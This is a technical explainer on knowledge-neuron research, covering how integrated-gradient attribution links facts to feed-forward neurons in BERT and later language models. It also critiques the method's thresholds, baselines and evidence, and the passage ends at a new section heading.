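# Knowledge neurons: attributing facts to single neurons, from BERT and GPT-2 to modern language models

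## Neurons in the feed-forward layers of a transformer

Researchers who work on knowledge neurons study whether they can trace a fact that a language model states, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, to single neurons. Dai and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, where they argued that a handful of neurons express each fact in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. These neurons are in the feed-forward layers of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Other researchers have since applied the idea to much larger models, some of which have feed-forward layers with a different design.

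### Facts, prompts and two kinds of model

A relational fact is a triplet of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). To test whether a model knows the fact, researchers use a cloze prompt, a sentence that states the fact with its object left out, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The model counts as knowing the fact if "Dublin" is its most probable answer. This is a weak criterion for knowledge, since a model may pass on one wording and fail on another. Most experiments on knowledge neurons measure changes in the probability the model gives the correct answer, or in a closely related quantity.

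BERT is an encoder. Given a sentence with one token (a word or a piece of a word) masked, it uses the text on both sides to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. GPT-2 and the Llama models are decoders, which predict the next token from the tokens before it. A decoder can complete "The capital of Ireland is", but not every prompt written for BERT ends with its blank. For products and their makers, Dai and colleagues used templates including "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]", where Y is the missing maker. In the second template, BERT can use the product's name to the right of the blank, while a decoder would have to predict the maker before the product is mentioned. Researchers therefore need to select or rewrite BERT prompts before using them with GPT-2 or Llama.

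Dai and colleagues examined BERT's neurons at the masked position. In a decoder, the corresponding position is the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

Encoders and decoders have mostly the same structure. The model turns each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in the standard version of BERT, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer (also called the MLP), which processes each position separately. Both layers add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.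 A decoder multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. In the Ireland prompt, the feed-forward layer at the last position can use information about Ireland only after attention has moved it there.

What the feed-forward layer does takes one line of algebra. Let x be the vector that enters the layer at some position. The layer multiplies x by a first matrix to get a longer inner vector, traditionally four times as long, applies a nonlinear function f to each coordinate of it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Without bias terms, and with n coordinates in the inner vector, this comes to

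FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

The vector kᵢ belongs to the first matrix and vᵢ to the second. In this literature, a neuron is one coordinate of the inner vector together with the output vector it scales. For neuron i, the number mᵢ is the activation and vᵢ is the output vector. Training fixes the kᵢ and vᵢ, so only the activations change from one prompt to the next.

It makes sense to look for units in the inner vector rather than the residual stream, because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. The inner vector cannot be rotated this way, because f acts on each coordinate separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked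 for small sets of components in Llama 3.1 8B that preserve the model's choice between singular and plural verbs when everything else is held at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the components were inner activations than when they were coordinates of the layer's output.

### The key-value memory reading

The formula resembles a lookup table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading kᵢ as a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, the activation as the strength of the match, and vᵢ as the value that the layer adds to the residual stream. Dai and colleagues built their hypothesis about facts on this reading, and Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, still present it as one interpretation of the layer.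 The formula holds for any such layer, even one with random weights, so whether a trained model's keys and values store anything that deserves to be called memory has to be tested empirically.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer decoder trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, collected the 25 text openings that most activated each neuron, and asked graduate students to look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Up to layer 9 the patterns mostly concerned the last word or words, and from layer 10 on they more often concerned the topic. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron fits poorly with the idea of one neuron for one fact, although some of the patterns overlap (the two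 for a neuron in layer 5 were "ends with the word 'press'" and "press or news related").

Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection to interpret the values. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final vector, to see which tokens scored highest. By this test, a neuron whose output vector ranks "Dublin" first would push the model towards "Dublin" whenever its activation is positive. They then compared each neuron's top-ranked token with the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. That is far too high to be luck, but most neurons still had no match.

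The low rate in early layers may reflect the limits of projection more than the neurons themselves. Projection assumes that a vector in the middle of the network means the same as it would at the end, which Geva and colleagues called naive. The assumption holds up fairly well for GPT-2. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist projected the whole residual stream after each block, a technique now known as the logit lens, and saw nonsense or crude guesses in early layers turn gradually into the final prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers gave "oreceptor", and only later layers gave the correct "oregressive". In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found the logit lens unreliable for two other decoders, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and warned that a model's representation of a feature can drift from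 layer to layer. An early neuron might therefore matter a lot for predicting "Dublin" even if its output vector doesn't project to anything like "Dublin".

Geva and colleagues found that a layer's predictions mostly combine the memories of many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or hundreds at once. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's summed output differed from the top token of every individual neuron in it. When one neuron did agree with its layer, the word was often a very common one such as "the" or "of". Dai and colleagues built on this work, but it gives no particular reason to expect that a few neurons contribute most of the prediction for a given fact, though it doesn't rule that out.

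### Ablation and amplification

Projection shows which tokens a neuron promotes. Testing whether the neuron affects the model's output for a given prompt requires changing its activation and running the model again. Ablation sets the activation to zero or another fixed value. Amplification raises it, and Dai and colleagues doubled it.

*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) uses a toy example to show how such changes affect probabilities. In a vocabulary of four tokens with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first token has a probability of 3%. If a neuron adds 3 to the first score and 1 to each of the others, that probability rises to 20%. Doubling the neuron's activation, so that it adds 6, 2, 2 and 2, raises it to 64%. Reversing the sign of that contribution lowers it to almost zero. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so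 a neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect as one that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1.

Zero, the obvious value for ablation, is not always a good one. If a neuron is strongly active on every prompt, setting it to zero puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and the resulting damage may have nothing to do with the fact being studied. Mean ablation, which Arora and colleagues used, replaces the neuron's activation with its average over many inputs. Resampling replaces it with the neuron's activation on another prompt.

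In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Yavuz applied several of these to the same neurons and got opposite answers. Qwen3-0.6B, a small decoder from Alibaba, had to choose the right capital from two options. Yavuz picked the 12 neurons on which the choice seemed to depend most. Zeroing them cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. By the usual standard, these would count as neurons for capitals. But when Yavuz gave them the activations they had on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same whichever country the question was about, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needs for the task, and there was no sign that it had removed anything about Paris or Stockholm. The test covers only ten questions and one small model, but it is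 enough to show that a drop after zeroing is, by itself, weak evidence that a neuron carries a particular fact.

Studies also differ in where they intervene. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token of the prompt. Yu and Ananiadou set the neurons' parameters to zero, which turns the neurons off at every position, including that of the word "Ireland".

### Gated layers

BERT and GPT-2 have the two-matrix layer described above. Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models have a different one, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. In a gated layer the activation is a product of two projections of the input:

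mᵢ = f(x · gᵢ) × (x · uᵢ).

The vector gᵢ comes from a "gate" matrix and uᵢ from an "up" matrix. A third matrix, the down-projection, holds the output vectors vᵢ, and the layer's output is still the sum of the mᵢvᵢ. Three matrices hold more parameters than two, so Shazeer cut the inner width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the test models the same size. The gated versions predicted held-out text slightly better. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these layers, reports that the SwiGLU variant remains the most widely used and appears in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Gemma's variant differs only in f.

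The first difference that matters when looking for knowledge neurons is that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative. In a plain layer, f lets large positive values through and maps negative ones to zero or just below, so a neuron either adds its output vector or does almost nothing. In a gated layer, the second factor can be strongly negative while the gate is open. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that the same neuron can then add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Such a neuron could raise the probability of "Dublin" on some prompts and lower it on others, like the neuron with the reversed sign in the toy example. Zero is the midpoint of its range, and doubling its activation strengthens whichever effect the prompt has produced.

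The key also changes, because a plain neuron responds to one direction of the input, kᵢ, while a gated one depends on two, gᵢ and uᵢ. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, analysed gated neurons that are strongly active. For large gate values, f(x · gᵢ) is close to x · gᵢ, so the activation is roughly the product of x · gᵢ and x · uᵢ. When the two factors are of similar size, the input direction that increases a positive activation fastest is uᵢ + gᵢ, and for a negative activation the relevant direction is uᵢ − gᵢ. These two directions are nearly at right angles. In the Gemma model they examined most closely, strong positive and negative activations were about equally common, and they treated every neuron as two features, one per sign. A gated neuron can still be read as a memory, but with two keys and one value that the layer either adds or subtracts.

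Later studies still define neurons in gated models in much the same way. Yavuz defines a neuron as one coordinate of the input to the down-projection, which is the product mᵢ, and Arora and colleagues use the same quantity. With this definition, the layer's output is still a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by one number, which is the property that matters most for attribution.

### How many neurons there are

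By that definition, the number of neurons is the number of layers times the inner width. BERT-base, which Dai and colleagues studied, has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons. Of the two decoders in Yu and Ananiadou's experiments, one has five times as many and the other almost ten times. The figures below for newer models are calculated from the dimensions that Shabalin and Piotrowski list.

| Model | Feed-forward layer | Layers × neurons per layer | Neurons | Length of residual stream vector |
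|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | plain | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 | 768 |
| GPT-2 large | plain | 36 × 5,120 | 184,320 | 1,280 |
| Llama-7B | gated | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | gated | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 | 4,096 |
| Gemma 3 27B | gated | 62 × 21,504 | 1,333,248 | 5,376 |

In all of these models, the neurons far outnumber the coordinates of the residual stream they write to, by 48 to 1 in BERT-base and 86 to 1 in Llama-7B. Their output vectors cannot all be linearly independent, so the effects of some neurons must overlap.

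Mixture-of-experts models split the feed-forward layer into many small networks and run only a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 30 layers, each with a shared network of 2,112 neurons and 128 experts of 704 neurons each. That makes 2,766,720 neurons in total, but the model does not use most of them for any given token.

Each neuron has a separate activation at every token of the prompt, which further increases the number of possible ablations. Even at a single position, zeroing neurons one at a time would take 36,864 runs per prompt for BERT-base and 352,256 for Llama-7B. Dai and colleagues avoided this search by estimating each neuron's contribution from gradients.

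## Measuring a neuron's contribution with integrated gradients

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues published integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each input of a neural network contributes to its output. Dai and colleagues applied the method to the neurons inside BERT. They gave each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer on a given prompt.

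### Why activations and single gradients are not enough

A neuron's activation alone doesn't show how much it contributes to the answer, because the output vector of a highly active neuron may have nothing to do with Dublin. Dai and colleagues compared ranking neurons by attribution score with ranking them by activation, selecting about four neurons per fact with each method. Zeroing the neurons with high attribution scores lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, while zeroing those selected by activation lowered it by only 1.5%. The neurons selected by activation had an average activation of 2.47 on prompts that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random prompts, so they were active almost regardless of the subject.

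The gradient is the rate at which the answer's probability changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. Unlike the activation, it reflects how later layers use the neuron's output. A single backward pass, from the output back through the layers, computes it for all neurons at once. But an inactive neuron can have a large gradient even though it contributes nothing on the given prompt. A common remedy is to multiply the gradient by the activation, or by the difference in activation between two prompts, as in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). A neuron that responds differently to "key" and "keys" then gets a high score only if the difference also affects the model's choice of verb.

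Even this product can badly underestimate a contribution. Once a model gives "Dublin" a probability close to 1, small changes in activation barely move that probability, so all gradients are close to zero, including those of the neurons that raised it. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this problem, known as saturation, as the reason for averaging gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value.

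### The attribution formula

Let mᵢ be the activation of neuron i on a prompt, and let Pᵢ(s) be the probability of the correct answer when one sets that activation to s and then runs the rest of the model. Pᵢ(mᵢ) is the ordinary probability, Pᵢ(0) is the probability with the neuron switched off, and Pᵢ′(s) is the gradient at s. In this notation, the score that Dai and colleagues defined is

Attr(i) = mᵢ × ∫₀¹ Pᵢ′(αmᵢ) dα.

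As α rises from 0 to 1, the activation moves from zero to its actual value. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and multiplying it by mᵢ converts this average rate of change into a total change. The same formula applies to a gated neuron with a negative activation, except that the path runs downwards from zero.

The integral has no convenient exact solution for a large network, so Dai and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20 evenly spaced points:

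Attr(i) ≈ mᵢ × [Pᵢ′(mᵢ/20) + Pᵢ′(2mᵢ/20) + … + Pᵢ′(mᵢ)] / 20.

They then kept the neurons that scored highly on most prompts for the same fact.

### One neuron at a time: plain ablation

Taken literally, the formula reduces to something much simpler. By the chain rule, mᵢ × Pᵢ′(αmᵢ) is the derivative of Pᵢ(αmᵢ) with respect to α. Integrating a derivative from 0 to 1 gives the difference between the values at the two ends, so

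Attr(i) = Pᵢ(mᵢ) − Pᵢ(0).

This is the drop in the answer's probability when the neuron is set to zero, which is plain ablation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) likewise treats a gradient-based score with a zero baseline as an estimate of the effect of setting a unit to zero. For a single neuron, running the model once with the neuron and once without it would give the exact drop, which 20 gradient calculations only approximate.

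Gradients save time only if each backward pass covers many neurons, which requires scaling those neurons together. Dai and colleagues reported an average running time of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which implies that they did this. Varying each of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons separately, in 20 steps, would have taken 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact, or about half a million per second, whereas scaling one whole layer at a time takes 2,160 per fact. An open-source reimplementation, *knowledge neurons*, takes about a day on one good GPU to process the same dataset of roughly 250,000 prompts, which is also too fast for varying neurons one by one.

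Arora and colleagues point out that all inputs move together in the original version of integrated gradients, too. Yet later papers have generally kept the notation for a single neuron. It appears in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which looks for neurons that help BERT choose between "this" and "these", and in *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), which looks for neurons behind gendered predictions in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. If Veloso and Schütze had moved one neuron at a time, their 20 steps would have required 9.2 million gradient calculations for a single Llama prompt, but they report that all their experiments together took about six hours.

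### A whole layer at a time

When researchers scale all n activations of a layer together, the probability becomes a function P(s₁, …, sₙ) of the whole layer, and the score becomes

Attr(i) = mᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂sᵢ (αm₁, …, αmₙ) dα.

∂P/∂sᵢ is still the gradient with respect to neuron i alone, but it is now computed with the entire layer scaled to a fraction α of its normal strength. The scores of all neurons in the layer add up to P(m₁, …, mₙ) − P(0, …, 0), the drop in probability from zeroing the entire layer at that token position. This property is called completeness. Each score is therefore a neuron's share of the layer's total effect, and no longer equals the effect of removing that neuron alone.

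The neuron scores in each layer sum to a different total. The totals for BERT's 12 layers need not add up to the answer's probability, because zeroing one layer changes what later layers compute. A neuron may score higher than a neuron in another layer partly because its layer has a larger total.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose that two neurons each add 4 to an answer's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, and the rest of the model contributes −2. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the logit z to a probability. With both neurons on, the logit is 6 and the probability is 0.998. Removing one neuron lowers the logit to 2 and the probability to 0.881, so each neuron scores 0.117 when varied alone. Removing both lowers the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.119, a total drop of 0.878. Scaling the neurons together divides this drop equally, so each scores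 0.439.

The same example shows the effect of saturation. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient at full strength would give a score of only 0.010. Approximating the integral with twenty steps gives 0.107, much closer to the exact value of 0.117 for a single neuron.

These two neurons are largely redundant, since either alone is almost enough. If the rest of the model contributes −6 instead of −2, both are needed, and the probability is 0.881 with both neurons, 0.119 with one and 0.002 with neither.

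| Pair of neurons | Score of each when varied alone | Score of each when scaled together |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant (rest of model contributes −2) | 0.117 | 0.439 |
| Both needed (rest of model contributes −6) | 0.762 | 0.439 |

Ablating one neuron at a time makes the redundant neurons look unimportant, and with more than two of them the scores would be even closer to zero. Scaling the neurons together gives them substantial scores, but it gives the same scores to indispensable neurons. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a score of 0.439 whether removing the neuron would cause a drop of 12 percentage points or 76. Redundancy is a realistic concern in feed-forward layers, where the neurons far outnumber the dimensions they write to.

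Ablation can even have the opposite effect from the one the scores predict. *Darkness Visible* (2026) replicated the method on 20 prompts, in one layer of 3,072 neurons. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. One possible reason is that whole-layer scaling averages a neuron's effect over states in which the rest of the layer is weak, so a neuron can have a positive score even if it lowers the probability at full strength. The 20 neurons may also interact in ways that their individual scores don't capture. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that, for reasons like these, researchers typically follow up gradient-based rankings with interventions.

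### The baseline

With a zero baseline, a neuron gets credit for the difference between its actual activation and zero. As with zero ablation, the drawback is that zero is an unusual state for a neuron that is always active. The neurons that Yavuz zeroed in Qwen3 would get credit on questions about every country's capital.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) discusses the same problem for input tokens. Its model was trained to fill in masked tokens at any position, so the mask token works as a baseline that represents missing information. Ordinary decoders have no such token, and the paper argues that they have never learned to treat an input vector of zeros as missing information.

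An alternative is to take the baseline from another prompt. To score neurons on "The capital of Ireland is", one could start from their activations on "The capital of France is". A neuron equally active on both prompts scores zero. For a single neuron, the derivation above still applies, but the score now equals the effect of replacing its activation with the one from the other prompt. Arora and colleagues used such pairs for verb agreement ("The parents" and "The parent") and used a zero baseline for unpaired text. The drawback for facts is that the score depends on which prompt supplies the baseline. A neuron that promotes European cities could score close to zero with the France prompt as the baseline and much higher with a prompt about Japan.

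Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed in 2019, varies the prompt instead of the activations. It moves the model's input step by step from a baseline to the real input and tracks each neuron's activation along the way. A neuron gets a low score if its activation changes only where the output is flat, however large the change. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes the method of Dai and colleagues as an adaptation of conductance. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) explains a score of this type for BERT models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query.

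### The target

Dai and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, and Veloso and Schütze did the same. With large decoders, researchers often use the logarithm of the probability instead. Rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and from 0.50 to 0.52 are equal in probability, but the first adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm and the second adds 0.04.

If we vary one neuron at a time, the choice between probability and log probability cannot change the neurons' ranking on a given prompt, because the neuron whose removal leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log probability. It can still change which neurons pass a threshold, since the gaps between scores change. If we scale the whole layer, the ranking can change too, because the logarithm gives more weight to the early part of the path, where the answer is still improbable. In the example with two redundant neurons, using log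 probability changes the single-neuron score to 0.124 and the joint score to 1.062, so the ratio between them grows from about 4 to more than 8.

Logarithms are convenient for answers of several tokens, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, so one can score each token separately and add the results. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) does this to find neurons that promote brand names. The sum can mix different kinds of contribution. If a model splits "Dublin" into "Dub" and "lin", a neuron's score may come from completing the spelling after "Dub", which requires no knowledge of Ireland.

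Both targets share a weakness, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe for multiple-choice questions in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. A neuron that promotes all four option letters raises the probability of the correct letter by taking probability from the rest of the vocabulary, without helping the model choose among the four. Li, Pang and colleagues kept the sum over steps but changed the target to the probability of the correct option among the four options. They also used neurons with strongly negative scores, which work against the correct answer. Dai and colleagues left these neurons out. Arora and colleagues used a different target, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, which also cancels anything a neuron adds to both.

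### The token position

In GPT models, *knowledge neurons* scores neurons by default at the last position of the prompt, the counterpart of BERT's masked position. When an answer has several tokens, it averages the scores for each token. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* also uses the last position, which moves forward as each answer token is added to the prompt.

Scoring neurons only at the last position, where the model produces the answer, excludes neurons that act earlier in the sentence. A neuron that is active at the word "Ireland" and helps the model retrieve facts about the country gets no score, even if the answer depends on it.

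### Cheaper scores

Even when whole layers are scaled together, running 20 steps for each prompt takes a lot of computation in large models. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, which studied models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, therefore used a score that needs less computation, and Yu and Ananiadou turned to a method without gradients.

Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. During that pass, RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the curved part of the gate function as constants, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, as in a gated layer. The model then behaves like a linear function, whose gradient is the same everywhere along the path. Multiplying the activation by a single gradient is therefore enough, and the scores still satisfy completeness. On verb agreement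 in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP beat integrated gradients with 10 backward passes in almost all settings. About 200 neurons selected with RelP were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly.

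## What a knowledge neuron is, and the evidence from BERT

A knowledge neuron is a neuron with a high attribution score for a fact's correct answer on most of the prompts that express the fact. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., preprint April 2021, revised for publication in 2022) sets thresholds for how high the score must be and how many prompts count as most.

### The procedure

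A neuron can score highly on a single prompt for reasons that have little to do with the fact. Some of the neurons that raise the probability of "Dublin" in "The capital of Ireland is ___" may respond to the phrase "the capital of", or to a blank at the end of a sentence. Dai and colleagues assumed that neurons of this kind would change with the wording, while the neurons that express the fact would stay the same. They therefore compared several prompts for each fact:

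1. Take several differently worded prompts that express the fact.
2. For each prompt, compute the attribution score of every neuron at the masked position.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass this cut on more than a certain share of the prompts.

For each relation, they started with a share of 0.7, which means at least seven of nine prompts, and raised or lowered it in steps of 0.05 until the relation's facts had between two and five neurons on average.

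The small number of knowledge neurons is therefore partly a product of the procedure. Dai and colleagues adjusted the share of prompts on which a neuron had to pass the cut until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. They would have raised the share if 40 neurons had passed on most prompts for a typical fact, and lowered it if the prompts had almost no neurons in common. The average they reported, 4.13 neurons per fact, does not show how many neurons contribute to an answer.

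The cut also favours small sets, because it is 0.2 times the single highest score. Suppose one neuron scores 0.10 on a prompt and 40 others score 0.015 each. The cut is then 0.02 and only the first neuron passes, although the other 40 have a combined score six times as high. The cut also has no minimum. Even if every score on a prompt is tiny, the highest-scoring neuron passes, so the procedure can find knowledge neurons for a fact that the model hasn't learned.

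### The test facts

The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset for testing whether models give the same answer to differently worded prompts. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. Some templates come from earlier collections and some from Wikipedia sentences, and annotators wrote the rest. Graduate students who checked a sample of the paraphrases accepted 95.5% of them.

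Dai and colleagues dropped relations with fewer than four templates. This left 34 relations and 27,738 facts, which gave 253,448 prompts, about nine per fact. They ran the procedure on BERT-base-cased, which distinguishes uppercase from lowercase letters.

BERT gets many of these facts wrong. Elazar and colleagues restricted BERT-base to the possible answers for each relation, which is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary. With one standard template per relation, it answered 45.8% of the prompts correctly. It gave the right answer with at least one template for 63.0% of the facts, and with every template for 27.0%. In the 2021 preprint, Dai and colleagues reported BERT's accuracy on four relations, including 43% for citizenship, 2.6% for place of birth and 1.1% for occupation. For most facts about birthplaces, then, the "knowledge neurons" raise the probability of a correct answer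 that BERT does not predict.

### The results

For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with each neuron's activation instead of its attribution score, again adjusting the share to get between two and five neurons.

| | Neurons selected by attribution score | Neurons selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
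| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when zeroed | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |
| Average activation on web text that states the fact | 0.485 | 2.47 |
| Average activation on random prompts | −0.018 | 2.24 |

The *knowledge neurons* developers repeated the zeroing and doubling tests on BERT-base-uncased, which ignores capitalization. They got similar results, except that zeroing a fact's neurons affected unrelated facts slightly more than in the preprint. One developer suspected that some of the "unrelated" facts were the same fact under another ParaRel identifier.

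Dai and colleagues' interpretation of these results combines six claims about BERT: a few neurons matter for each fact, the same neurons matter however the fact is worded, they are specific to that fact, they store it, they lie in the upper layers, and editing them edits the fact. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For instance, four neurons could have a large effect on BERT's answer without storing anything about Ireland.

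### Whether a few neurons matter

The evidence for the first claim is the zeroing and doubling. The changes of 29% and 31% are average relative changes in probability, so they don't show how often BERT's answer changed. A fall of 29% could take an answer from 0.80 to 0.57, where it is still BERT's first choice, or from 0.010 to 0.007, in which case it probably wasn't the first choice to begin with.

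The doubling result must come largely from answers BERT was unsure of. A probability above 0.76 cannot rise by 31% without exceeding 1, so less probable answers had to rise by more than 31% for the average to reach that figure.

The comparison with neurons selected by activation is also fairly weak, since those neurons are active on almost any prompt. A stricter test would use neurons that scored just below the cutoff, or neurons that score highly for another country's capital. Still, four neurons are only about 0.01% of the 36,864 in BERT-base, and it was not obvious beforehand that so few could have an effect this large. The tests support the claim that a few neurons matter, but they provide no evidence that the number of neurons that matter is small.

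### Whether they are the same across wordings

The procedure keeps only neurons that several wordings have in common, so this claim is closer to an assumption than a finding. Dai and colleagues tuned the share of wordings in which a neuron must appear until two to five neurons remained. Relations therefore end up with about the same number of knowledge neurons, however much those neurons vary between wordings. The share each relation needed would show this variation. A share of 0.3, for example, would mean that the neurons vary a lot from one wording to the next.

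Work by Elazar and colleagues gives some reason to expect variation. They found that BERT-base gives the same answer to two wordings of a fact only 58.5% of the time, and 63.8% of the time for facts that it gets right at least once. At least part of what determines the answer must therefore change with the wording. They also examined BERT's final-layer vectors at the masked position, where Dai and colleagues looked for neurons. The vectors clustered mostly by template rather than by subject, so the vectors for two countries in the same sentence tended to be more similar than those for one country in two different sentences.

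To test the neurons on new wordings, Dai and colleagues used Bing to collect up to ten web texts per fact that mention both the subject and the object, then masked the object. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts collected for the subject alone, with a random word masked. So the neurons found with ParaRel's templates also respond to sentences that weren't written for the test.

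But the two groups of texts differ in which word is missing, as well as in whether they state the fact. In the first group the missing word is always the object, such as "Dublin", while in the second it can be any word, including a verb or a preposition. A neuron that becomes active whenever BERT is about to predict a city would distinguish the two groups just as well as a neuron for the capital of Ireland.

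### Whether they belong to the fact

Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 neurons on average, about 30% of the average set, while two facts with different relations share 0.09. The second figure is small in absolute terms, but it is about 200 times the overlap expected between two random draws of four neurons. Dai and colleagues concluded that the neurons their method selected were more exclusive than those selected by activation, and the table supports this.

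The comparison accounts for the relation but not the answer. A neuron that promotes "English" whenever the model has to name a language could appear among the knowledge neurons for the language of every English-speaking country. Many answers in ParaRel are repeated. Elazar and colleagues found that always guessing a relation's most common answer was right 23% of the time. Dai and colleagues did not separate pairs of facts with the same answer from those with different answers, so the 1.23 neurons in common may reflect the relation, the answer or both.

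Comparing different wordings of the question about Ireland cannot remove neurons that promote capital cities in general, because they score highly on every wording. The to-do list for *knowledge neurons* included the missing step of using negative examples, which express a different fact in the same way. For example, one could use "The capital of France is ___" and discard the neurons that also score highly for Paris.

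Their worked example shows how easily a fact can be confused with its answer. The aim is to find the neurons for Paris being the capital of France, but the prompts also include one about the location of the Eiffel Tower and one about the most populous city in France, which are different facts with the same answer. A neuron that scores highly on all the prompts is more likely to be a neuron for the word "Paris" than for the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

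A few examples in the preprint suggest something more specific. Dai and colleagues found five neurons for the fact that English is the official language of Solomon Islands. The neurons' average activation was 11.08 on a sentence that states this fact. It was at most 0.24 on two sentences that mention both English and Solomon Islands without stating the fact, one of them about teaching English there. The neurons evidently respond to more than the two names. However, they might respond to the phrase "official language" whichever country the sentence is about, and testing this would require sentences about other countries.

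### Whether they store the fact, and where they lie

Dai and colleagues say in the abstract that the neurons "express" a fact, but in the preprint's discussion they refer to "the neurons that store facts". A neuron expresses a fact in their sense if it affects the probability of the answer. Storing the fact would require the neuron's parameters to contain the information that links Ireland to Dublin.

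Zeroing and doubling test only the weaker claim, that the neurons affect the answer, and not whether they store the fact. If earlier layers had already computed the answer "Dublin" and the neurons found by the procedure only amplified it, zeroing those neurons would still lower the answer's probability. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only sentences with a single missing word, and they left open whether a model can use the stored knowledge for anything else, such as reasoning.

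Most of the knowledge neurons are near the top of BERT's 12 layers. The five neurons for Solomon Islands, for example, are in layers 8, 10 and 11. This agrees with the shift from words to topics that Geva and colleagues saw in their decoder.

The method may also favour the upper layers. In early layers, attention may not yet have brought information about the subject to the masked position, so the neurons there would have little of it to use. And if Dai and colleagues scaled all the neurons in a layer together, a single threshold across all 12 layers favours neurons in layers with large total scores.

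The last of the six claims is that editing the neurons edits the fact. The initial evidence for it was three examples of updated facts and an experiment in erasing whole relations.

### The early debate

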